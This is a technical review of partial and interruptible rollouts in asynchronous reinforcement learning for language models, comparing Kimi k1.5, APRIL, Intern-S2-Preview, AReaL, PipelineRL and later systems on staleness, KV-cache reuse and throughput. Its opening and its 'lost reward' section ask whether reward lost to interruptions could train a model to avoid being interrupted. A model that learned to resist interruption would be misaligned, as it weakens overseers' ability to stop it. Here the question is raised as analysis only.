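# Partial and interruptible rollouts in asynchronous reinforcement learning for language models

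## Why training systems interrupt unfinished answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model produces. Developers give the model a problem, let it write several answers, score them, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers used this method to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of their answers are tens of thousands of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

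Long answers delay training when a system needs a whole batch before it can update the model, because it has to wait for the slowest answer. Many systems avoid this wait by interrupting the unfinished answers, updating the weights, and then letting the answers continue. This raises the question of whether an interruption ever reduces the model's reward, and so whether training could teach a model to avoid being interrupted.

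### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. It gives a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. Every update changes the model's weights and creates a new *policy version*. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most systems share. The system draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes a group of answers to each one, sampling tokens according to their probabilities so that the answers differ. Generating an answer for training is called a *rollout*. It produces a *trajectory*, which contains the prompt, the model's tokens and any tool outputs, in order.

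A scorer then gives each trajectory a reward. It may compare the final result of a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on a program. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) follows common practice and gives a non-zero reward only at the last token, for a correct answer. It applies no discount for length, so the *return*, the total reward of a trajectory, is a single number for the whole answer.

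A raw score is a poor guide to what the policy should change. A correct answer to a problem that the policy always solves teaches it nothing. Training algorithms therefore use an *advantage*, which measures how much better a trajectory did than some baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. For answer $g$ to prompt $i$,

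$$\hat{A}_i^{(g)}=\frac{r(x_i,y_i^{(g)})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{(g)}$ the answer, $r$ its reward, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one answer out of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning, although the system has paid for all of its tokens.

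The update itself is easiest to see in REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, which Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, use as the general form. In slightly different notation from theirs,

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_k}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big|_{\theta=\theta_k}\Big]$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the weights of version $k$, $\pi_{\theta_k}$ the policy with those weights, $\alpha$ the step size and $R(y)$ the reward. Moving the weights along the gradient makes the answer $y$ more likely, and the reward scales the size of the move. GRPO replaces $R(y)$ with the advantage, so an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Practical algorithms add safeguards against overly large steps.

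An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient splits into a sum with one term per token:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

When the whole answer gets one score, that score multiplies every term, so a token in the first line gets as much credit or blame as the last token, even if the system paused for an hour between them.

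The subscript in the formula also means that the answers must come from $\pi_{\theta_k}$, the version that the step is about to update. Data that meet this condition are *on-policy*. The simplest way to meet it is to run the loop synchronously, finishing all rollouts before the update and starting no new ones until it is complete.

### The slowest answer in the batch

Synchronous training works badly because answers differ greatly in length. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the lengths for a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and tasks that a second model judges. Three quarters of the answers ended within roughly 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest reached the limit of 16,000. Processors that held short answers finished early and sat idle until the whole batch was done. In slides on their system, Fu and colleagues give the example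 of a batch of ten-minute prompts that takes two hours because it includes a single two-hour prompt.

Extra hardware does little to speed up these stragglers. A model generates an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The processor spends most of this time moving data from memory, so it is efficient only when it works on many answers at once. Fu and colleagues note that spreading a batch over more devices leaves each device with fewer answers, and beyond some point adding devices no longer raises throughput. In the traces in *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer sequences in a batch, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took between 30% and 80% of rollout time. During that time, there was on average at most one active sequence for every two processors. Models that act as agents can also be delayed by waiting for their tools to respond. For a coding agent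 in *Heddle* (2026), the slowest trajectory took more than four times as long as the median.

The share of a training step spent on rollouts depends on the workload. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. The 70% is from Gao and colleagues, who found 72% for mathematics, 66% for code and 71% for the judged tasks. The 85% is from traces that Hu, Yang and colleagues collected themselves for *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025). The figure of over 90% is less well supported. Zhou and colleagues, one of the survey's two sources for it, took it from work on the training framework OpenRLHF. The 2024 version of that work, *OpenRLHF* by Hu, Wu and colleagues, gives 80% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and its timings for the finished framework put generation at 263 of 471 seconds, or 56%. *History Rhymes* (2025) provides better support for the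 high figure, with direct measurements of 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a code model at a limit of 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% at 32,000 or longer.

Gholipour and colleagues found much lower shares in their own runs, 49% and 58%. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 processors for 60 steps, with prompt and answer lengths taken from a commercial service's records. The 58% came from a variant with answers lengthened to imitate long reasoning. The 90% figure therefore doesn't hold for every run, but the share does rise with answer length, and answers tend to get longer during training. In *History Rhymes*, the mean length rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens within 320 steps. The share overstates waste, because it includes time when processors are doing useful work. The *BatchGen* traces show the idle time more directly.

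Even so, training can take a lot of processor time. Hu, Yang and colleagues cite a ByteDance training record in which 385 steps with a 32-billion-parameter model took 11 days on 128 processors, or about 40 minutes a step.

Discarding the long answers would be easy but harmful. Models can learn a lot from long answers, according to *DORA* (2026), and Gao and colleagues warn that leaving out the prompts that produce them distorts the training data. Some remedies let every answer run to its end. Hu, Yang and colleagues use a small draft model to propose several tokens at a time, which the policy then checks together. This made training more than 1.7 times as fast without changing the distribution of answers. The *BatchGen* system spreads the last few answers across the idle processors, which cuts rollout time by 5–10%. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement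 Learning* (2026), each generating process finishes its current small batch before it loads new weights.

Interruption lets a training system update the model without waiting for the longest answers to finish. The system that trained Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stops long answers when they reach a token budget and continues them in a later iteration. AReaL and PipelineRL, two asynchronous training systems, update the model's weights while it is still generating answers.

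### The KV cache and staleness

To choose the next token, a language model relates the current position to every earlier one, using intermediate results called keys and values for each earlier token. Recomputing these at every step would be very slow, so the system stores them in a *KV cache*. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes two phases of generation. Prefill processes the prompt and builds the cache, and decoding reuses the cache to produce one token after another. The contents of the cache depend on the weights that produced them. A system that resumes an answer under the same weights can reuse a saved cache. After a weight update, the old entries no longer match what the new model would compute, and AReaL, for example, discards them and runs prefill again over the prompt and the partial answer. This leaves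 the tokens unchanged but takes extra processor time. *DORA* reports measurements showing that this time grows steeply with the length of the text, so it is greatest for the long answers that a system is most likely to interrupt.

*Staleness*, or policy lag, is the number of updates between the policy version that generated a token and the version the trainer is updating with it. In a strictly on-policy step, it is zero. Suppose version 10 writes the first half of an answer, version 12 writes the second half, and the finished answer waits in a queue until the trainer is updating version 13. The tokens then have a staleness of 3 in the first half and 1 in the second. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while a finished answer waits for the trainer. Long answers can build up more lag during generation because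 more updates can happen while the policy is writing them. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which high staleness degraded learning. Staleness is a defect in the data and can arise without any change in an answer's score.

### Pause, cut and restart

Engineers use "interruption" for events that differ in what happens to the partial answer. In a *pause*, the system stores the tokens and later continues from the same point, so the scorer receives one complete answer. APRIL, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses pauses. It starts more rollouts than it needs, stops when enough have finished, and stores the rest in a buffer. In the next iteration, it resumes these before starting any new prompts.

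A *cut* permanently stops an answer at a limit, so the fragment becomes the whole trajectory. Its reward depends on the scoring rules. A scorer that checks for a final result will usually find none, and may give the fragment zero, as it would a wrong answer. The system can also leave the fragment out of training.

A *restart* discards the partial answer and keeps only the prompt. In RollPacker, a system by Gao and colleagues, prompts that are unfinished when a short round ends go into a queue, and the policy later answers them from the beginning in a round without early stopping. *DARTS* (2026) notes that restarting keeps the data strictly on-policy but requires computing the answer again, while pausing saves the work but lets in some off-policy tokens. A restarted answer is a new sample, so it may differ from the abandoned one in length and result.

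### What it means to lose reward

The question can now be put exactly: when does an interruption lower the reward credited to the policy's tokens? Let $h$ be the prompt together with the tokens already in place when the interruption comes, and let $R$ be the reward that training credits to the trajectory. The difference that the interruption makes is

$$\Delta(h)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,\ \text{no interruption}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,\ \text{interruption}]$$

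An interruption causes *lost reward* when $\Delta(h) > 0$. Both expectations must start from the same $h$, because systems mostly interrupt long answers, and hard problems tend to produce both long answers and low scores. Simply comparing interrupted with uninterrupted answers could therefore show a gap in reward even if the interruptions had no effect.

Scoring an interrupted answer as zero affects training differently from dropping it. Suppose that three of four answers to a prompt are on course to be correct. Without interruption, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.58. Now suppose the system cuts off one of the three just before its final line and the scorer gives it zero. The rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantage of the cut answer falls to −1. Training then makes every token in that answer less likely, including those in its sound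 reasoning. If the system had instead dropped the answer from the batch, its tokens would have had no term in the update.

This is why the size of $\Delta(h)$ matters for what a policy can learn. In the update formula, an event during generation can affect learning only through the answers that enter the batch and the numbers that multiply their gradients. A pause that changes neither has no effect on the weights. If interruptions do reduce reward, the policy can avoid some of them by producing shorter answers, which are less likely to be unfinished when the system stops. Training would then favour brevity beyond what the task itself rewards, whether or not the model had any concept of an interruption.

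## Stopping at a token budget and continuing in a later iteration

The easiest time to pause an answer is between two training iterations, when generation has to stop anyway. A *partial rollout* is a rollout that the system stops before it is finished, stores, and continues in a later iteration. *Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) traces the idea to SEED RL, a 2020 distributed system for conventional reinforcement learning. In *Kimi k1.5*, the Kimi Team (2025) used partial rollouts to train a model on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Moonshot AI's later model Kimi K2 also used partial rollouts, according to *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*.

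### Kimi k1.5's token budget

Partial rollouts don't require a fully asynchronous system. The Kimi Team uses them in a system it calls "iterative synchronous", where each iteration has a rollout phase and a training phase that take turns on the same processors. Switching from training to generation takes less than a minute, and switching back takes about ten seconds. The trainer never changes the weights while the policy is generating. Only the workers within the rollout phase run asynchronously, so one can start a new prompt while another is still generating a long answer.

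In the rollout phase, every rollout has the same fixed budget of output tokens. The team's diagram shows four ways for a rollout to leave the iteration:

- The policy finishes its answer, and the rollout stops normally.
- The rollout reaches a length limit, and the system cuts it.
- The text starts to repeat itself, and the system ends the rollout early, sometimes with a penalty.
- The system saves the unfinished rollout so that it can continue later.

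The team doesn't define the length limit. Since the system saves answers that exceed the token budget, the limit is presumably the maximum length of a whole answer. In a separate training phase meant to shorten the model's answers, the team sharply lowered this maximum to penalise overlong answers, even ones that might have been correct. An answer that reaches the maximum is therefore cut off and can lose reward, while one that reaches the token budget is saved and continued later.

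A saved rollout goes into the replay buffer, which also supplies the trainer's data. In the next iteration, a worker retrieves the prompt and stored tokens, and the updated policy continues generating from there. The KV cache is lost because the system shuts down its generation software after each rollout phase to free memory for the trainer. The updated policy therefore has to run prefill over the prompt and stored tokens before it can add a new one.

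The scorer judges the completed answer. The basic reward is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. For code, the scorer runs test cases. For mathematics, it uses a reward model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, which was right about 98.5% of the time in the team's spot checks. The trainer then subtracts the mean reward of the answers to the same prompt. After an initial period, the team also adds a length reward, multiplied by a weight. For a correct answer $i$, it is

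$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{\text{len}(i)-\text{min\_len}}{\text{max\_len}-\text{min\_len}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the answers to that prompt. The shortest answer gets +0.5 if it is correct, and the longest gets −0.5. A wrong answer gets the same value when it is negative and zero otherwise, so it never gains from being short. This gives the policy a reason to be brief, but the reason has nothing to do with pausing. The formula uses the total number of tokens, so an answer written over three iterations gets the same length reward as an identical answer written in one.

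The trainer can also leave some segments out of the loss. The team describes this only as a way to optimise learning further, and doesn't say which segments it left out. It does say that the current iteration's segment needs on-policy computation, while the system reuses earlier segments from the buffer, so the natural choice would be to train on the last segment alone.

### A 20,000-token answer

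Suppose the budget is 8,000 tokens per iteration and an answer is 20,000 tokens long. Over three iterations, version 10 of the policy generates the first 8,000 tokens, version 11 the next 8,000, and version 12 the last 4,000. Each iteration waits for at most 8,000 tokens of this answer, whereas a synchronous system without a budget would wait for all 20,000.

If the trainer uses only the last segment, the answer contributes

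$$\hat{A}\sum_{t=16{,}001}^{20{,}000}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

to the update. Only 4,000 of its 20,000 tokens, or 20%, receive a gradient. The advantage $\hat{A}$ still comes from the reward for the whole answer. If version 10 found the key idea in its first thousand tokens, training gives credit for the write-up and none for the idea.

The last segment's share of the tokens also depends on where the answer ends. An answer of 16,500 tokens would have only 500 in its last segment, or 3%, while one of 24,000 would have 8,000, or a third.

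With a suitable baseline, leaving out the openings of long answers doesn't have to teach the policy to be brief, even though only short answers get credit for how they begin. Suppose that half of the answers to a prompt take a short route, which fits within the budget and succeeds 40% of the time, while the other half take a long route that succeeds 80% of the time. With the average reward of 0.6 as the baseline, short answers have an average advantage of −0.2 before any scaling. Training on their openings therefore makes the short route less likely, as it should, though the effect is half as strong as it would be if the long answers' openings also counted.

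Without a baseline, every correct short answer would make the short route more likely, with no long answers to offset this, so training would favour the worse route. The baseline prevents this only if it includes both short and long answers, and the Kimi Team's description doesn't specify how the system computes the mean when answers to one prompt finish in different iterations.

Resuming also takes extra computation. In the example, version 11 must process 8,000 old tokens and version 12 must process 16,000, in addition to the prompt. Tong and colleagues note that the computation for attention, in which the model relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the text's length. If updates come at regular intervals, the number of resumptions also grows with length, so total attention computation grows with the cube. They consider this prohibitive for long contexts, although their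 post is a work in progress and their experiments are unfinished.

Resuming adds less computation when the budget is large. The two resumptions in the example need about 80% of the attention work of a single pass over the finished answer. A 128,000-token answer would need 15 resumptions, which together take about as much attention work as five full passes. Prefill also processes many tokens in parallel, so it is much faster than generating them again. Recomputation is a bigger problem for systems that change the weights every few hundred tokens.

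### APRIL stops when enough answers are finished

Tong and colleagues describe Kimi k1.5 as stopping all rollouts once it has enough samples, but the Kimi Team describes a fixed token budget. Stopping once there are enough samples is how APRIL works. APRIL has no token budget for each iteration, so it can pause an answer after ten tokens or ten thousand, depending on when the batch fills up.

Zhou and colleagues tested APRIL on the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using three sets of mathematics problems and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. Each update uses 256 answers, eight for each of 32 prompts. APRIL starts 512 answers, eight for each of 64 prompts, and pauses the rest once it has the 256 needed for the update.

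A prompt counts as finished only when all eight of its answers are complete. If six are done and two are still running, the six stay in the buffer, so the trainer always compares a full group. Zhou and colleagues found that waiting for the slowest answer in a group was mostly not a problem, because answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. The standard deviation of length was about 4,000 to 4,500 tokens across a whole batch, but within a single prompt's group it was typically below 1,500 tokens with GRPO and 2,400 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

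The table shows the change in rollout throughput and then the percentage-point change in accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Algorithm and model | DAPO-Math-17k | DeepScaleR | DeepMath-103K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4B | +24.4%; +0.6 | +31.8%; +1.1 | +37.7%; +8.2 |
| GRPO, 8B | +26.4%; +0.4 | +34.7%; −0.7 | +49.5%; +2.6 |
| DAPO, 4B | +9.0%; −0.1 | +13.5%; +1.2 | +9.8%; +12.8 |
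| DAPO, 8B | +8.7%; +0.7 | +8.5%; −1.6 | +10.2%; −0.4 |

Zhou and colleagues give an average throughput gain of 22.5%, though the twelve figures average 22.0%. The mean gain is 34% for GRPO but only 10% for DAPO. Without APRIL, the DAPO runs already generated more tokens per second than the corresponding GRPO runs, so they probably had less idle time to recover. The abstract also mentions a third algorithm, GSPO, but the tables have no results for it.

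Throughput here means tokens generated per second of rollout time, so training as a whole speeds up by less. For the same number of tokens, 22% more throughput shortens a training step by about 9% if rollouts take half of it, and by about 16% if they take 90%. Faster generation is also less useful if the model learns less from each token. Gholipour and colleagues argue for instead measuring the cost of reaching a given level of quality, which would capture both effects.

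Pausing did not generally reduce accuracy in these results, but they are weak evidence that it improves accuracy. Most of the average gain of 2.1 points comes from two runs, both with the 4B model on DeepMath-103K. Without those runs, the average gain is 0.4 points. Accuracy fell in four of the twelve comparisons. One of the two runs, which used DAPO, also had an unusually low baseline of 53.5%, while the other eleven baselines were above 62%.

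Zhou and colleagues report that answers in several baseline runs suddenly grew until they all hit the length limit, which lowered rewards and test scores. They never saw this with APRIL and suggest that slightly older data may stabilize training. If the 53.5% baseline came from such a run, the largest gain would come from APRIL avoiding this failure rather than from better learning in ordinary conditions.

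APRIL puts a lot of older text into its batches. In the main text, Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the tokens in a step are carried over from paused answers. In the caption to the same analysis, they instead write that about 40% of rollouts contain some older text, which could mean far fewer tokens. Either amount is hard to reconcile with *DARTS*, which describes the off-policy data from such methods as "negligible". However, the text was never very old, since no answer spanned more than five successive policy versions. Zhou and colleagues leave open what would happen with more.

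APRIL resumes paused answers before it starts new prompts, so long answers still enter training, but later. The first batch is skewed toward prompts with short answers because those finish first. Later batches include the long answers held over from earlier iterations.

### Intern-S2-Preview keeps a record for every token

*Intern-S2-Preview* (Intern-S2-Preview Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, August 2026) describes a similar design at a much larger scale. It covers a series of scientific models, the main one with 397 billion parameters. Each batch for reasoning tasks contains 8,192 completed answers of up to 65,536 tokens each.

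The system keeps the processors busy by sending a new request whenever an answer finishes. Once it has enough completed answers for a batch, it pauses the unfinished ones and saves their text. The same processors then switch to training. After the update, the system loads the new weights and continues the paused answers. As in APRIL, only complete answers enter a batch.

The main difference is that the system records, for every token, which policy version generated it and the token's probability under that version. The trainer uses these records to compute an *importance ratio*, the token's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the version that generated it. It limits this ratio to a fixed range and multiplies the token's gradient by the result. Tokens from earlier segments therefore still contribute to the update, except for a small number that the trainer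 masks because the generation and training software compute different probabilities for them.

The system discards an answer if its oldest segment is more than three policy updates behind the version being trained. An update here is presumably a whole training phase, because each batch goes through eight optimiser steps, and if each step counted as an update, a single pause would disqualify an answer. An answer that needed five successive versions would have an oldest segment four updates old, so this system would discard it, but APRIL would keep it.

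Most paused answers are eventually finished and receive their normal reward, but the system drops those it has paused too often from training. It doesn't score the dropped answers as zero, so their tokens aren't penalised directly. However, the dropped answers are the slowest, which tend to be the longest, and any correct ones lose the credit they would have received without the pauses.

*Intern-S2-Preview* encourages brevity separately from the pauses. For prompts that the model usually solves, the trainer gives shorter successful answers more weight. The team reports that rollouts became about twice as fast and training as a whole 1.7 times as fast, but credits those gains to speculative decoding with a small draft model, so these figures don't measure the benefit of pausing.

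### What pausing saves and what it leaves to correct

With these designs, most processors don't have to wait for the last few answers, and the system doesn't have to regenerate long answers from the beginning. But the system must run prefill each time it resumes an answer, and some answers contain tokens from more than one policy version, so the training data are no longer strictly on-policy.

Kimi k1.5 can leave out old segments, which removes the tokens with the greatest mismatch but also loses their training signal. APRIL keeps these segments, and its results suggest that training can tolerate text a few versions old. *Intern-S2-Preview* also keeps them but adjusts their weight. *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, the documentation for the training framework OpenRLHF, recommends enabling off-policy correction whenever partial rollouts are used. It also advises users to check first that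 training works in synchronous mode, because combining partial rollouts with asynchronous training can hide problems caused by other settings.

Even training on the last segment alone doesn't make the data fully on-policy. In the 20,000-token example, version 12 generated the last 4,000 tokens, but it was continuing 16,000 tokens from versions 10 and 11. Version 12 might rarely have generated a similar prefix itself, so training still uses contexts that came from older policies.

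## Changing the model's weights in the middle of an answer

Kimi k1.5 and APRIL pause answers when generation has to stop anyway so the same processors can switch to training. An asynchronous system gives generation and training separate processors, so both can run all the time. The trainer then produces new weights while the generators are partway through many answers, and the system needs a rule for when to switch those answers to the new weights.

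The system can let the generators finish their current answers before loading the new weights, or it can do an *in-flight weight update*, loading them immediately and continuing each answer from its latest token. An in-flight update leaves a KV cache computed with the old weights. AReaL discards this cache and recomputes it, while PipelineRL keeps it.

### AReaL rebuilds the cache

AReaL uses three quarters of its processors for generation and the rest for training. Fu and colleagues chose this split after early experiments in which it gave higher throughput than an even one. An update goes through five steps:

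1. The trainer collects a batch of finished, scored answers, updates the weights and saves them to shared storage.
2. A controller sends an update request to the rollout workers.
3. Each worker stops all of its answers, whatever token they have reached, and loads the new weights.
4. The worker discards the old KV cache and runs prefill over each prompt and partial answer with the new weights.
5. Generation continues until the answer ends or the next update request arrives.

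Fu and colleagues call this *interruptible generation*. Unlike Kimi k1.5, AReaL has no token budget, so the length of a segment depends on how much a worker generates between two updates. A long answer can go through many updates. AReaL scores and trains on each answer once, after it is complete. A staleness limit, which the next section covers, stops generation from running too far ahead of training.

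After the fourth step, the worker is in the same state as if the new model had processed the prompt and the partial answer as input. The worker then samples the next token from exactly the new model's distribution given that text.

The amount of extra prefill depends on how often updates arrive. If an update arrives every 8,000 tokens during a 32,000-token answer, the worker has to reprocess 8,000, then 16,000, then 24,000 tokens. That is 48,000 in total, or 1.5 for each token in the answer. If an update arrives every 500 tokens, there are 63 updates and the total is about a million, or 31.5 for each token in the answer. Even though prefill is fast, at that rate it would take up a good deal of the generators' time.

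### How much interruption speeds up AReaL

Fu and colleagues measured the effect of interruption by switching it off. On 4 machines with 8 processors each, interruption raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 17% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the controller had to wait for the longest response.

AReaL's better-known speedup, of up to 2.77 times, is for the whole asynchronous system compared with synchronous training. The table gives training hours for AReaL, for its own synchronous variant and for verl, an open-source training framework. Fu and colleagues estimated verl's hours from its measured throughput.

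| Model | verl | Synchronous AReaL | AReaL | Speedup over synchronous AReaL | Speedup over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.77 | 2.27 |
| 7B, mathematics | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.27 | 2.05 |
| 14B, code | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.23 | 2.03 |
| 32B, code | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The 2.77 speedup was measured on the smallest model, against the slower of the two baselines. Against verl, the speedup ranges from about 1.5 to 2.3. Interruption probably accounts for a small part of it. If the 17% gain for the 7B model carried over in full to the training time of the larger run, the rest of the system would still have to speed up training by a factor of about 1.9. But Fu and colleagues tested interruption on only 4 machines, while the full runs used 16 to 48, so interruption's share of the speedup at full scale is uncertain.

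The faster training did not visibly reduce quality. AReaL's final scores were within 0.2 points of the synchronous variant's for three of the models and 1.4 points higher for the 14B model. Each score comes from a single run, so differences this small are weak evidence that either method is better.

### PipelineRL keeps the cache

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two loops that run at the same time. The generating loop sends finished answers to a queue, starts new prompts to keep the number of answers in progress constant, and loads new weights if the trainer has them. It then generates the next tokens and repeats. The training loop makes its current weights available to the generators, takes a batch from the queue and performs one optimiser step.

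The generators therefore receive new weights after every optimiser step. They pause only long enough to load the weights, then continue with their existing KV cache.

Piché and colleagues split the speed of learning into two factors,

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta t}=\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta S}\times\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta t}$$

where $R$ is the average reward, $S$ the number of answers the trainer has processed and $t$ the time. The first factor is how much the policy learns from each answer, and the second is throughput.

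A conventional system alternates between generation and training, so it has to trade how busy its processors are against how up to date its training data are. It can generate enough answers for $G$ optimiser steps at once, and a larger $G$ keeps its processors busier. But each step changes the policy, so the later steps train on increasingly outdated answers.

In PipelineRL, the oldest tokens are those at the start of the longest answers. Their lag is the number of optimiser steps that fit into the time it takes to generate such an answer,

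$$g_{\max}=\left\lceil\frac{t_{\text{gen}}}{t_{\text{train}}}\right\rceil$$

If the longest answer takes ten minutes and a training step takes 30 seconds, the answer's first tokens are 20 steps old when it finishes, while its last tokens are almost new.

Overlapping the two phases can raise throughput a lot even at the same maximum lag. Piché and colleagues calculated this for 128 processors and answer lengths spread evenly up to a maximum. Their unit of time is the shortest in which one processor could theoretically handle one token. The conventional system generates 18.3 tokens per unit and trains on 26.0, but it can only do one at a time, so its overall rate is

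$$\frac{1}{1/18.3+1/26.0}\approx 10.7$$

PipelineRL uses 44 processors to generate answers. Because each always has 192 answers in progress, together they generate 16.9 tokens per unit of time, while the other 84 processors can train on 17.1. The overall rate is the lower of the two, 16.9, almost 1.6 times the conventional rate.

For their main experiment, Piché and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model on 17,000 mathematics problems. Training ran on 128 processors for 1,000 optimiser steps, with 1,024 answers per step. PipelineRL reached the same reward as a conventional system with $G=32$ in about half the time. They chose $G=32$ for the baseline because it was the largest value at which conventional training remained stable, while training at $G=64$ diverged.

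The twofold gain is partly an estimate. Piché and colleagues imitated a conventional system with a modified version of PipelineRL on 4 machines, then calculated how fast it would have run on 16.

PipelineRL's gain came from throughput. Per answer, it learned as well as the conventional runs with $G=8$ and $G=16$, while the conventional run with $G=32$ eventually fell behind. Its trained models scored about as well as published models trained from the same base model. With a batch size of 4,096, PipelineRL reached 84.6% on the MATH500 benchmark and 19.8% on AIME 2024. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier project, reached about 82% and 20% with a third more training answers.

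PipelineRL learned this well even though some of its tokens were older than any in the conventional runs. The oldest had a lag of more than 50,000 answers, or about 49 optimiser steps. To see how much the age of the data mattered, Piché and colleagues calculated the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\bar{w}^{\,2}}{\overline{w^2}}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average importance ratio in the data and $\overline{w^2}$ the average of the squared ratios. If all the data come from the current policy, every ratio is 1 and so is the effective sample size. As the ratios become more unequal, it falls toward 0. PipelineRL's value stayed close to that of the conventional run with $G=8$, while the values for $G=16$ and $G=32$ dropped during training. The maximum lag is thus a poor measure of how off-policy the data are, since only the beginnings of long answers reach it.

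### How a stale cache affects generation

A layer of the model computes its output $o_t$ at position $t$ from a query $q_t$ and from the keys $k_s$ and values $v_s$ at positions up to $t$:

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$. When PipelineRL updates the model, the new weights compute $q_t$, but the keys and values for the earlier part of the answer still come from the old weights. The next token then has a distribution that neither version would have produced by itself. The output $o_t$ also feeds into the next layer's keys and values at position $t$, which stay in the cache and affect later tokens.

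Piché and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained the same Qwen model for 222 steps and saved a checkpoint after each one. They then imitated in-flight updates by switching to successive checkpoints while generating text, up to a maximum lag of 32. With a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, this meant switching every 64 tokens, except that the first switch came after 128. They started from checkpoints 0, 100 and 190 because the policy may change faster at some stages of training.

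For each starting point, the experiment compared three ways of generating text: in-flight updates with the old cache, in-flight updates with a recomputed cache, and conventional generation from the starting checkpoint alone. It measured each one's distance from the newest checkpoint by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Text from the starting checkpoint alone diverged more from the newest policy as the lag increased, while text from the mixture of checkpoints stayed much closer to it at all three stages. Keeping the old cache raised the divergence only slightly compared with recomputing the cache, and Piché and colleagues take this as support for their choice to keep it.

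The test is weaker evidence about much longer answers. AReaL trained on answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, 16 times the length in this test. The test was demanding in one respect, because its updates were only 64 tokens apart, while 32 updates during a 32,000-token answer would be about 1,000 tokens apart. The range of versions would be the same, but the new weights would use far more old cache entries, and the differences would have many more tokens over which to build up. Whether they build up or fade is an open question. A higher learning rate could also make the old entries more inaccurate, because each update would change the weights more.

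The training run provides stronger evidence than the divergence test because it shows the effect on learning. It used old caches throughout, with lags longer than the test's 32 steps, and the policy learned as much from each answer as it did in the conventional runs. That result covers only one 7B model on one kind of task. Piché and colleagues regard the stale cache as a risk and suggest recomputing it after each update, which would somewhat reduce throughput.

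### Recent systems differ in what they keep

Several later systems also keep the cache. *Motif 3* (2026) trains specialist models using separate pools of processors for generation and training. After each optimiser step, the generators pause briefly at a common boundary, load the new weights and resume, with unfinished answers and their caches still in memory. Keeping these in memory prevents a deadlock in which processors wait for one another, and lets generation resume immediately. Motif 3 also trains only on answers that are at most one optimiser step old. This probably prevents the caches behind its training data from becoming very stale, so it is a weaker test of old caches than PipelineRL.

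*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that stops all unfinished answers at the next token once it has enough training data, much as APRIL does. As it generates each token, the system stores the KV cache and the expert routing, which is the choice of which of the model's specialised subnetworks process the token. After the update, the new checkpoint reuses both, so the system needs no prefill. It has to keep this data for every unfinished answer, and releases it as soon as the answer is complete. The same mechanism lets a training job give up its processors to a more urgent job without losing progress.

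The developers want interrupted answers to continue "as if never stopped". They do if the weights are unchanged, such as when the interruption happens because another job needs the processors. After a weight update, the text and cache are the same, but a different policy generates the next token.

The training framework in *Miles v0.1* (2026) lets users choose what happens to unfinished requests when it updates the weights. By default, it retracts them and resumes them under the new weights. It can also abort them or leave them in place during the update. Aborting doesn't work with the framework's session server, which can't handle losing a session's tokens partway through a trajectory, so Miles doesn't start a run that combines the two. It does allow retraction with that server, so retraction evidently keeps the tokens.

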